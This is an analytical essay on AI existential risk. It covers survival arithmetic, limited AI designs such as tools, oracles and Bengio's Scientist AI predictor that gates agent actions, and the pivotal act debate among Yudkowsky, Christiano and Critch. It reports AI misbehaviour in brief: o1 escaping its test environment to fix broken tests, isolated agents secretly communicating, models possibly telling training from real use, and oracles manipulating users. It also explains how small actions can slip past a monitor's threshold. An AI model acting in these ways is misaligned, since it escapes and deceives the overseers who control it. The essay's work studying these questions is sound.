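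Dewey's model treats each project as a step, so ten projects in a month are as dangerous as ten in a decade, and a decade without projects adds no danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) discusses a "Russian roulette" model of technology that works the same way. Running the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, but stopping before the dangerous ones reduces it. This favours halting AI development before dangerous systems exist. Once they exist, people may keep using them during a halt, and each further year of use adds a state risk that the halt doesn't remove.

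### When shrinking risks are enough

Humanity can have a good chance of surviving indefinitely even if the risk never reaches zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show this by adding up the risk over all future time. If the total is *X*, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is

*S* = e^(−*X*)

which is above zero only if *X* is finite. The same condition applies to risks counted year by year, provided that no single year is certain to bring disaster. A constant yearly risk of 10% adds up without limit. Risks of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on never add up to more than 20%, however long the series continues. Multiplying the chances of surviving each year (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …) gives about 81% in the long run.

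A falling risk is not always enough, as the middle row of this table shows:

| Yearly risk | Survival after 10 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | less than 0.01% | 0% |
| 10% divided by the number of the year (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% …) | 74% | 59% | 0% |
| Halves each year (10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% …) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the middle row, the risk approaches zero, but so slowly that the total still grows without limit.

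The bottom row is relevant to proposals for a pivotal act, a single AI-assisted action that permanently and greatly improves the odds of surviving the arrival of advanced AI. Suppose the yearly risk stays at 10% for two years and then a perfect act eliminates it. The chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, the same as if there were no such act but the risk halved every year. If the act takes five years to prepare, the chance falls to 59%, and any danger in the act itself lowers it further. Gradual improvements that come quickly enough can therefore do as much good as one decisive act.

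Halving the risk every year is demanding, because by the tenth year the risk would have to be about 0.02%. If it halved only every three years, starting with three years at 10%, the long-run chance of survival would be 54%.

There is some reason to think a steady effort could keep reducing the risk. *What is existential security* quotes an example from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which the risk is 1% in the first century and falls by a tenth in each century after that, giving humanity a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord argues that this needn't take ever more work, because one action can lower the risk in many later periods. Protective uses of limited AI could have similarly lasting effects. When an AI system finds a security hole and somebody repairs it, later attackers can't use that hole either. But new software brings new holes, so defenders make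 lasting progress only if they remove weaknesses faster than others create or discover them.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example of a similar contest. The risk at time *t* is

*A* / (1 + *t*)²

where *A* is the level of technology and the divisor represents safety policies and tools that improve with time. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the total risk is 2, which leaves a 14% chance of surviving forever. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total is infinite and the chance is zero. The safety measures improve just as fast in both cases, but in the second they can't keep up.

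Trammell and Aschenbrenner nevertheless argue that speeding up all technology together will typically lower the long-run risk, because richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. Their conclusion depends on good policy that adjusts as the danger grows. It offers little reassurance about a fast takeoff, or about one in which dangerous abilities improve much faster than defences. Using AI specifically for protection might help with the second problem, since it would speed up defences without increasing the danger equally.

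Dewey himself favoured gradual work in 2014. He thought it was "probably too hard" to plan and carry out a complete solution, because people knew too little about AI. He proposed helping future decision-makers understand the risk, coordinate with each other and learn more about technical safety. Based on the history of climate science, he thought this might take tens to hundreds of years. If the takeoff lasts only months, people will have to finish most of that work beforehand, or AI systems will have to do it much faster than people could.

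## What makes an AI system limited

Dewey's AI-empowered project needs AI that can help end the risk period without people having to trust it with the decisions. Whether such a system can exist depends on what its developers limit, because a system can be weak in one respect and extremely strong in another. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player but do nothing else.

### Five dimensions

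Autonomy is how much a system does between human decisions. Breadth is the range of tasks it can do, and capability is how well it does them. Access is what the system can reach and change, such as files, bank accounts, laboratory equipment or the opinions of people who read its answers. Here, a system has goals if it selects its outputs for the effects they will have. A goal may be small and temporary, like booking a flight, or open-ended, like making a company as profitable as possible.

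These dimensions can vary separately. A program that bids in online auctions may run unsupervised for months but be useless for anything else. A language model that answers questions in a text box has great breadth but hardly any access until somebody connects it to other software.

In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a limit based on three of the dimensions. Developers could build systems with one or two of autonomy, generality and high capability, but not all three. He considers systems with only one of these features the least troublesome. Examples are the auction program (autonomy), a small language model (generality) and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go (capability). Systems with two of the features are more useful and more dangerous, and he expects that managing them will take major efforts.

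A regulator could apply this rule without knowing a system's goals, which is an advantage when developers can't reliably identify them either. But each feature is a matter of degree, so someone has to set a threshold for each. The rule also allows a general and highly capable system that lacks autonomy, even though autonomy is often the easiest of the three to add.

Aguirre therefore also asks for strict control. People should stay closely involved in what the system does and make the important decisions themselves. When the system acts alone, its developers should guarantee the limits on its actions, which means stating the probability of failure and justifying that number. He hopes that some properties can be proved mathematically, such as that a person can always switch the system off.

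### Oracles, genies, tools and services

Bostrom sorted possible superintelligent systems by what people would ask of them. An oracle answers questions. A genie, which other writers call task-directed AI, carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign, the type in Dewey's scheme, has a broad and lasting mission.

An oracle needs little access, and some of its answers can be easy to check even when they are hard to find. Bostrom still saw several dangers, which Gwern Branwen summarises in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An oracle with the goal of answering correctly might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or simplify the world to make it easier to predict. Even an oracle that worked perfectly could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

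Karnofsky proposed tool AI as a further type in 2011 and developed the idea in a 2012 critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no goal that tricking him would serve.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given the data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows a person the calculation, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, and lets them accept or reject the action. He thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the step that follows it and choose the safer option of displaying the result.

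A system can easily display a plan that is just a route on a map. If a plan has ten thousand steps, the system has to leave most of them out of its summary, and it may omit the drawback that matters most to the user. Branwen credits this point to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, and adds that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the world could get general ability from many separate AI services, without building any single all-purpose agent. Each service would have a bounded job, such as translating a document, designing a component or training another service. Drexler takes the importance of concerns about dangerous agents for granted, in a passage quoted in the forum comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*.

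| Type | Autonomy | Breadth | Goals | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Very low | Any | None of its own | Its display |
| Oracle | Low | Usually broad | At most, to answer well | Its answers |
| Task-directed AI (genie) | Until the task is done | Any | One bounded task | Whatever the task needs |
| AI services | Within each job | Narrow each, broad together | One bounded job each | Whatever each job needs |
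| Sovereign | Full | Broad | Open-ended | Wide |

The table has no column for capability because any of these types of system could be weak or superhuman. The labels "tool" and "oracle" therefore don't indicate how much harm a person could do with a system.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a detailed design for a highly intelligent system without goals, which he calls Scientist AI. In June 2025, he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if developers can make an AI honest, they can make it safe.

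Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning what a system can do in the world. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one should prevent most loss-of-control disasters. For extra safety, their proposed system, Scientist AI, restricts two. It would have no goals and could only report probabilities, so developers could make it as intelligent as they can.

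Scientist AI has two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how simple it is, then averages their predictions. Suppose two theories fit equally well and are equally simple, but one gives an action no chance of causing harm and the other gives it a 40% chance. Scientist AI should report 20%. An ordinary neural network might settle on the first theory and report no danger.

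Two features of the training are meant to keep the system from acquiring goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls one of them contextualisation. If a web page says that a certain chemical is harmless, the training data record that a particular author made this claim on a particular date, and the system has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Only things like measurements and proofs enter the data as facts. The system can then learn from what people write without copying their opinions or aims.

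The other feature is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the system for the effects of its predictions. If the developers of a traffic predictor kept whichever version proved most accurate in use, they might select one that caused traffic jams by predicting them, since drivers would react to its forecasts. Scientist AI is allowed to predict the consequences of its own answers, but its developers must not choose between versions based on the consequences that followed.

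### How a predictor could block an agent

A Scientist AI could check another system's actions before they take effect. In the 2025 design, an agent proposes an action, such as deleting files. The Scientist AI generates the plausible interpretations of the applicable safety rules and estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them. If the probability is above a threshold that people set, the surrounding software rejects the action. It might then ask a person or switch to a simpler, safer system.

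The 2026 paper gives an exact rule for the case in which the possible danger comes from releasing one of the predictor's own answers. The same arithmetic works for an agent's action. Let *H* be the harmful event, and let

Δ = logit *P*(*H* if the action goes ahead) − logit *P*(*H* if it doesn't)

where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. If the result is negative, Δ counts as zero. The software blocks the action if Δ is at least α, the threshold.

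Suppose *H* is a serious data leak, with a probability of 0.1% if the agent does nothing and 1% if it acts. Then Δ is about 2.3, and a threshold of 1 would block the action. If the probability without the agent's action were already 50%, an action that raised it to 51% would have a Δ of only 0.04 and would go ahead, even though it adds slightly more risk (1 percentage point) than the blocked action (0.9 points). The same threshold can therefore allow larger increases in risk when the risk is already high.

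Small risks can also add up. With α at 0.1, fifty actions that each have a Δ of 0.09 would all pass. If their effects simply accumulate, the chance of a leak would rise from 0.1% to about 8%. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the total but don't specify how to keep a long series of actions within it.

People also have to define *H*. The 2026 paper acknowledges that writing a definition able to withstand a system searching hard for loopholes might amount to solving alignment. Scientist AI reduces this difficulty by considering several readings of a vague rule and counting the danger under each plausible one, but it can't help with a harm that nobody thought to include.

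### The safety case so far

Even a design without goals could go wrong in training, so the 2026 paper tries to bound the chance of getting a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would let through too much harm. The central result is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

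The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because, under consequence invariance, training does not favour dangerous predictors. To argue that *R* is small too, they imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To allow a widespread disaster, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

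A neural network's mistakes are seldom independent, however. A predictor that underestimates the danger of emotional dependence might make the same mistake with every user. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but without that assumption the example gives little idea of how small *R* is. The paper notes that experiments could show that a proposed value of *R* is too low but couldn't prove it correct on their own.

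LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions. The argument covers the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals, but not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that developers build around the predictor. LawZero is now working on such agents. Honest mistakes could be serious, because a predictor with no evidence of a new kind of attack may report a low risk and let the attack through.

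The safety case also describes a system that doesn't fully exist, since it states what contextualisation has to achieve but gives no finished method for doing it. As a short-term substitute, Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt existing language models to estimate harm, which is quicker but starts from models that learned by imitating people. Starting from such models may be risky. In experiments LawZero reports on its research page, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. One of the disturbances is a common training technique, so a model might be able to distinguish training from real use and behave differently in each.

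### Why tools might not stay tools

The main objection to relying on limited AI has three premises: useful work needs planning, people can easily turn a planner into an agent, and agents outcompete tools. If all three are true, a world that starts with safe tools will soon be full of agents.

Many jobs do require planning. A system that helps contain a dangerous AI project has to consider what the project will do next and how it might respond. But a system can plan without carrying out the plan, and a plan needn't serve an open-ended goal. Bengio and colleagues describe how Scientist AI could plan research by estimating how much each experiment would reduce uncertainty about which competing theory is right. People would then choose and run the experiments. They concede that asking for complete plans of action is riskier, since even a predictor might recommend gaining power or resources if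 many successful plans involve this.

The 2025 paper describes how to turn a planner into an agent. Somebody asks the system what to do next to reach a goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. A short program can run this loop without a person. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post that grew out of a discussion with Dewey, argues that a tool might recommend being turned into an agent, because its task is to find the plan that makes the best use of its owner's resources, which include the AI itself.

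This shows that "tool" often describes how people are using a system rather than a property of the system. It doesn't show that an honest predictor has hidden aims, because the person who builds the loop supplies the goal. The new danger is therefore mainly misuse or a badly chosen goal, and the remedy is to control who can use the predictor and what they can connect to it. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* predicts that tools will be turned into agents but still describes them as useful components, because people can more easily find and fix faults in an agent built from them.

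Some systems may also become more like agents without anyone building a loop. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AI to succeed at harder tasks makes it more persistent and more inclined to take the initiative. When some of OpenAI's tests for its model o1 turned out to be broken, the model got out of its test environment to fix them. This is a serious problem for language models rewarded for getting results, but a weaker objection to Scientist AI, which avoids that kind of reward. However, nobody has yet tested the Scientist AI design at full scale.

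One of Branwen's two reasons to think that agents will outcompete tools is economic, because human approval takes time. If a person's checks take up half of a process's time, speeding up everything else can at most double its pace. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess tournaments that paired people with programs, people chose most of the moves at first. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, were increasingly deciding games.

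The economic prediction has held up well, since leading AI companies now compete to sell agents. But a predictor used for protection doesn't have to replace agents in the market, because the company that runs an agent can also run a predictor to check it. An automatic check takes far less time than a human one, and the popularity of agents makes such checks more necessary.

Branwen's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent. An agent can choose to only give answers, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can also choose what to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, and it became superhuman only after it began playing against itself.

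This argument is more damaging to Scientist AI, because Bengio and colleagues say that a predictor must be at least as capable as the agent it guards. If agents learn better than predictors, the predictor will fall behind. However, many of the actions that Branwen lists take place inside the computation, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, and a predictor can take them without having goals in the outside world. AlphaGo's practice games were also simulated. Bengio and colleagues use Go as an example themselves, arguing that a good world model would let Scientist AI generate its own practice material in the same way.

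The comparison with Go is optimistic, because the rules of Go fit on a page and a predictor would have to learn the rules of the world from incomplete data. Drexler expected narrow services to win economically despite the benefits of agency, but the present market for general agents is evidence against that prediction. The objection therefore succeeds against a plan in which the whole world builds only tools. It succeeds against using predictors to guard agents only if prediction can't keep up with the agents, and nobody has settled whether it can.

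### Hard cases

Bengio and colleagues would say that even an apparently limited system, such as a program that sorts emails into safe and suspicious, has a preference if its makers count a missed attack as twice as bad as a false alarm, because that choice goes beyond the data. The preference is harmless while the program can only label emails. If a company uses those labels to lock employees out of their accounts, the program gains access even though its code hasn't changed.

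A predictor is less limited when its outputs trigger actions automatically. Navigation apps such as Waze only suggest routes, but so many drivers follow them that critics in Los Angeles and elsewhere blame them for worse traffic. Removing the driver's choice would complete the change from advice to control. A predictor that automatically blocks other systems' actions also has access, though usually of a safer kind. Blocking an agent from deleting files is a safe default, but blocking one that is trying to keep a power station from overheating could be disastrous.

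A very capable bug-finding model that works under human direction, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, may have little autonomy and no goals beyond its instructions. Those limits reduce the danger of an accident but do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because attackers can use a list of bugs as easily as defenders can. Safety depends on who directs the model and on whether anyone can steal it. Under Aguirre's rule, a model like this would need careful management even if it acted only when asked.

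The hardest case is a large team of agents that are each limited. A thousand agents that can each work for only an hour can together do half a year of one person's full-time work on a single project if each leaves notes for the next. Narrow agents can likewise combine their skills. Keep The Future Human approves of such composite systems as long as people can follow and control the whole. That condition is difficult to meet. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate. The safety case for Scientist AI covers a single predictor, and whether it holds for several that interact is still an open question.

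### Which limits lower the danger

A limit is most useful if it still works when the system or its user tries to get past it, so a real lack of ability is the best protection. Someone who steals a model trained only on protein shapes can't use it to break into a bank. The lack has to come from how developers built the model, because telling a general model to discuss only proteins leaves its other abilities in place. Aguirre warns that when developers release a model for anyone to modify, users can usually remove its safeguards.

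Limits on access can also help prevent both accidents and misuse if separate software enforces them and the developer keeps control of the model. A model on a computer without a network connection can't email anyone, but it can still influence the people who read its answers. This protection therefore weakens as the model becomes more persuasive and its readers more trusting.

Removing an AI system's goals protects against accidents but not misuse. It is also the hardest limit to verify, because tests may not reveal hidden goals. LawZero's safety case therefore relies more on how the predictor is built and trained than on how it behaves.

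Requiring human approval limits autonomy only if the reviewers understand what they are approving and have time to refuse. Someone who approves hundreds of actions an hour, or a plan too long to read, provides little oversight. Time limits and narrow roles for individual agents are also weak if the agents can pool their work, so developers have to set limits for the whole team.

Which of these limits are practical depends on the protective job. A program that recognises known malware can be narrow, so that it would do little harm if stolen. Finding unknown flaws takes broad programming skill, which would also be useful to an attacker, so developers have to rely on restricting access. A system that advised governments on stopping dangerous AI projects would need wide knowledge, sensitive information and an ability to plan. Restricting it to giving advice would be a meaningful limit only if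 officials could judge the advice for themselves.

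## Stopping all dangerous projects with one decisive act

The most ambitious proposed use of a limited AI system is to end the risk period with a single action. A careful developer would build a system just strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project in the world, use it only for that, and then take its time over everything else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this kind of action a "pivotal act". He later argued that no weak AI could carry one out.

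### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky's *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online alignment reference work Arbital, defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, such an act settles the outcome in humanity's favour or drastically improves the odds. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, even though the outcome would still be uncertain, while raising it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

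The definition is strict because Yudkowsky expected people to stretch it. Almost any project has some indirect connection to humanity's survival, and its supporters will be tempted to rely on that. One of his examples is an AI that can only produce proofs of theorems people chose beforehand. A program checks each proof and then discards it. This would be very safe, and it might help mathematicians, some of whose work might help alignment researchers. But nobody knows of a theorem that would save the world if we learned it was true. Arbital lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as an achievement that would not be pivotal, because it would leave the alignment problem unsolved.

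*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a forum post, complains that many people use the term too loosely, applying it to anything that would delay advanced AI by a few years or decades. A delay can qualify if somebody has a plan for using it. One reply gives the example of a plan that is sure to succeed if humanity survives six more years, so a six-year delay would be enough. Without such a plan, the same danger returns when the delay ends.

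Yudkowsky judges whether limited AI is worth building by whether it could perform a pivotal act. For him, the central question is which pivotal act an AI could be restricted to that would make it much safer to build. Safe systems that can't perform any pivotal act are easy to make. His examples are a rock painted with "2 + 2 = 4" and Google Maps, which Karnofsky had used as his model of a safe tool.

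### MIRI's minimal aligned AI

MIRI gave its fullest account of how such an act might fit into a larger strategy in a fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2017). It reasoned backwards from a good long-term future, which it thought would require a stable period for humanity to decide what it wants and learn to build fully autonomous AI safely. Somebody would first have to end the acute risk period, because people who make irreversible decisions in a hurry are likely to make catastrophic mistakes. Ending it would take a powerful new technology, and MIRI thought an AI-empowered project of the kind Dewey had described was the most likely way to get one in time.

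The project would build what MIRI called a minimal aligned AGI and use it to automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks, just enough to end the risk period. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. A minimal AGI has only the capabilities its task requires, because each additional capability would also have to be aligned and would add another way to fail.

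Some readers thought "minimal" meant that developers could do as little alignment work as possible. MIRI's Rob Bensinger corrected them in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. He said developers should make the system as safe as they can and also keep its capabilities low, and that it should still fail safely if it turns out much smarter than they intended. He therefore put little trust in measures such as limiting the system's computing power so that it can't do harm. He preferred that the system never look for solutions its builders don't want, rather than look for them and fail.

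MIRI set demanding conditions for the builders too. They would need strong security, secrecy about their research, and a large enough lead over competitors to spend substantial time on safety. Their managers would have to accept a decision by the technical staff to delete the code and abandon the project. The builders would also have to know which problem each part of the system was working on, which is especially hard with trained neural networks. MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions. It was describing the course of events it would find least surprising if everything turned out well, and was not planning to build the system itself.

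There might also be little time to find suitable builders. Earlier that year, MIRI's senior staff had concluded that AGI was likely to arrive sooner than they had thought, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017).

### The argument against weak pivotal acts

The 2017 plan would be much easier if the AI could be so limited that nobody had to align it. Yudkowsky rejected this possibility in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, now published by MIRI. He expects that five other developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can, so a harmless system is useful only if it stops them. His example is a sponge, which is harmless, but building one won't prevent a competitor from ending the world six months later.

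A weak AI that could end the danger would have to meet three requirements at once:

1. It is weak enough to be safe even though nobody has solved alignment.
2. It is strong enough to stop every other project from building a dangerous AI.
3. It can do something that people can't already do, since otherwise they wouldn't need to wait for AI.

Nobody has named a pivotal act that a limited AI system could perform, and Yudkowsky concludes that there isn't one. The other developers don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. Defeating them would take a system that can find strategies its makers could not, and he thinks such a system can't be safe merely because it is weak. To indicate how much power a pivotal act would take, he usually gives the example of destroying all the world's AI chips. He doesn't recommend this, and he thinks it slightly overestimates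 the power needed.

By "solving alignment" he means only getting a powerful system to carry out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His argument is compatible with MIRI's 2017 plan, which called for a system that was both aligned and limited, because he rules out only using limits as a substitute for alignment.

### Testing the three requirements

An unaligned system can be safe because it is narrow, not only because it is weak. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is far better than people at a hard scientific problem but cannot deceive anyone. Yudkowsky objects that useful abilities carry over to other tasks, since a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. But driving either car takes the same skill, whereas predicting protein shapes and deceiving people have little in common. His objection is stronger for a system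 that has to act against unwilling opponents, because it would need to predict what they will do. A narrow system might supply a decisive technology, but people would have to use that technology themselves.

Yudkowsky also argues that nobody could rehearse a pivotal act. A system can't make a thousand failed attempts at something that affects the whole world, so it would have to apply what it learned in safe training to a dangerous task it had never performed. Christiano disputes this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expects early systems to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects alongside people. People could also check the systems' proposals, since in almost every field checking a solution is much easier than finding one. That is a good reason to trust an AI-designed component that engineers can test, but a weaker reason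 to trust a long plan for stopping hostile competitors, because the important parts of the plan wouldn't get a real test until somebody carried it out.

The requirement that an AI stop every other project assumes that it must act alone. Governments already have courts and police, and they might use them if an AI produced convincing evidence of danger. Yudkowsky dismisses a mild version of this idea, in which GPT-4 improves public debate by posting scientific arguments on Twitter. He is right that better arguments don't close laboratories by themselves. But if governments lack evidence, an AI that supplies it doesn't also need the power to close them.

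People may be unable to do something because nobody knows how, or only because it would take too long or cost too much. For example, programmers know how to look for flaws in software, but they can't examine all the software in the world. An AI that did so would need speed more than superhuman insight. It would meet the requirement of doing something new and could do a great deal of good, but it wouldn't stop anybody from building a dangerous AI.

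Nobody has publicly named a weak pivotal act, and Yudkowsky says people have looked for one. However, someone who had found a way to shut down every AI project on earth might have good reasons not to publish it, so the lack of a public example is weaker evidence against the existence of one than it first appears. His argument is still strong against the idea that a harmless AI system could end the danger alone, but it matters much less if a limited system only has to do part of the work.

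### Whether small improvements add up

Christiano thinks the search for a pivotal act is misguided. In his view, aligned AI systems can shorten the dangerous period by speeding up alignment research and by demonstrating the risk convincingly. They can also use up "free energy", the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively, such as poorly defended computers or profitable business that nobody has taken, and none of these contributions has to be decisive. Christiano expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the company may already be close to that point.

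Many small improvements could together reduce risk substantially. Suppose humanity faces a 50% risk of catastrophe, and ten separate measures each remove a tenth of whatever risk remains. The first measure raises the chance of survival only from 50% to 55%, far from a pivotal change, but all ten together raise it to 83%. This assumes that each measure works equally well against every threat. If half of the original risk comes from AI systems capable enough to get past all ten, the chance of survival rises only to 66%.

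Yudkowsky expects nearly all the risk to come from systems like that. Christiano agrees that AI could take over abruptly, but he thinks somewhat weaker systems will come first and will either greatly advance human research or do serious damage in less exotic ways. Small measures would then have time to work, and people would have some warning if they were not enough.

The two sides also define success differently. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI wants a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. Christiano wants to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them. Partial measures together might achieve Christiano's aim, but they could hardly provide the guarantee MIRI wants.

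In the discussion under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one critic compares the problem to running a nuclear power station, where firefighters can sometimes prevent a disaster but most of the safety comes from layers of protection that stop one failure from causing another. Bensinger replies that such general rules don't help people recognize exceptions, and that AI is too new for past experience to be much of a guide. Another difficulty with the comparison is that the owner of a power station can install every layer, whereas a careless AI developer may refuse to install any. The layers would have to be ones that others can put in place without that developer's help, such as better-secured computer networks.

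### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

*"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, argues that preparing for a pivotal act could make the world more dangerous, even if such an act were possible. Critch objects to the plan in which one developer uses safe AI to shut down all the others by force, through sabotage or threats. He accepts that AI could cause human extinction and that one of the other projects will probably do so if the world lets them continue, but he denies that the first developer with safe AI should therefore attack the rest.

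One of his reasons is the effect on competitors. Employees change jobs, so other companies would learn of the plan. They would fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would race harder to get powerful AI first.

The plan would also damage the organisation that adopted it. It would have to recruit people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and as it grew, these people would start to distrust each other. Once they had a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. In a later essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch adds that the company's chief executive would have reason to worry that an employee prepared to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might steal a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

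Christiano argues that a developer with a large enough lead to impose one limited policy on the world could impose any other policy too. Governments would correctly see this as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond. A promise to use the AI only once would be hard to believe, because the developer would still have it afterwards.

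The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied to Critch that the drawbacks of acting alone must be compared with the difficulty of getting the major governments to act together. Wentworth thinks aiming to act alone is several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for hostile reactions. He is right to ask for the comparison, but he offers no calculation to support his estimate. Another commenter doubts that the plan would make the race much worse, since companies already have plenty of reasons to race. This answers Critch's point about competitors better than his point about the organisation itself.

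As a compromise, Scott Alexander suggests in the same discussion that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a good person who happens to gain the ability should use it. He doubts that this would speed up the race, since good people shouldn't mind which of them gains it first. But developers rarely agree on who the good people are. If each company considers itself good, its competitors have nearly as much to fear as if it had openly declared a plan to carry out a pivotal act.

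Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to shut down dangerous AI in an emergency by disabling its hardware, as long as AI companies are not the ones planning to do it.

### Pivotal processes

Critch proposes reaching the same result through many institutions. A pivotal outcome is a change that puts humanity on a safe path, and a pivotal process is a series of steps by different states and companies that together bring it about. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a worldwide network of devices can shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if some organisations designed the devices and various countries chose to install them. Critch expects the process to be safer because the world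 would change piece by piece, and easier because nobody would appear to be taking over. He admits that it would require solving a great many coordination problems.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening than his own mainly because it is vaguer. He asked who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. Those questions apply to any form of AI policing, including one that governments agree to, and some also apply to a pivotal act. As another commenter pointed out to Critch, if somebody destroyed the world's AI chips, governments would treat the attacker as an enemy and rebuild the factories. The attacker would have to keep preventing this indefinitely, a far larger job than the bounded task in MIRI's plan, and might end up as a kind of world government.

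Wentworth doubted that governments would cooperate even after seeing alarming demonstrations. He argued that they had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though its risks are easier to understand than AI's and there is far less money in it. About a year later, he wrote that he deserved to lose some credit for this argument because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development, though he still didn't expect a ban.

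Bensinger worries mainly about delay. He expects an AI to destroy the world within a few years of somebody building AGI unless something prevents it. Careful developers will already be slower than careless ones, and every additional committee or partner would slow them further. Even a process that causes no disaster itself is unsafe if a disaster happens while people are negotiating. He cites the ban on some COVID-19 tests in the United States early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from bad tests but did much more harm by leaving people without any tests.

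A fast takeoff makes this worry much more serious, because states would have to design an immune system, agree on it and install most of it beforehand. But a fast takeoff also leaves less time to prepare for a pivotal act, because the developer has to align the system first.

A sudden jump in AI ability would strengthen the case for a pivotal act more clearly than fast progress alone would. A project that jumped far ahead might briefly be able to stop the others, and there would be no slightly weaker systems to help in the ways Christiano describes. If progress were fast but continuous, several developers would probably have similar systems at any given time, and none could easily overpower the rest.

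Neither side has much evidence about which approach is more likely to work. In the discussion of Critch's later essay, one critic guesses that deliberate pivotal acts have a 2–5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger gives the same range for pivotal processes, assuming something does save the future.

### How much time an act would buy

Under Yudkowsky's definition, a pivotal act doesn't have to solve alignment itself. One example in Arbital is an AI that creates computer simulations of fifty human researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. The simulated researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail. But each week would give them about 190 years of working time, so even a short delay could be long enough.

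An act that only stopped competitors would give the remaining project more time, perhaps not much, without speeding up its work. *Shutting down all competing AI projects* (2024), first published as *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time*, describes a scenario in which people with enhanced intelligence build a limited AI that removes all the time pressure created by other AI projects. They may still face time pressure from within their own project.

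Such pressure could have ordinary causes. The governments backing the project might fall out, for instance, or its members might fear losing control of the limited AI and rush to build a more powerful one first. If *E* is the time until competitors recover and *I* is the time until the people in charge feel compelled to act, then

usable time = the smaller of *E* and *I*

Suppose competitors need ten years to recover and alignment takes six, but the alliance in charge would hold together for only two. The project would run out of time four years before finishing, even though competitors would not yet have recovered. A stronger act against competitors would increase *E* but wouldn't help.

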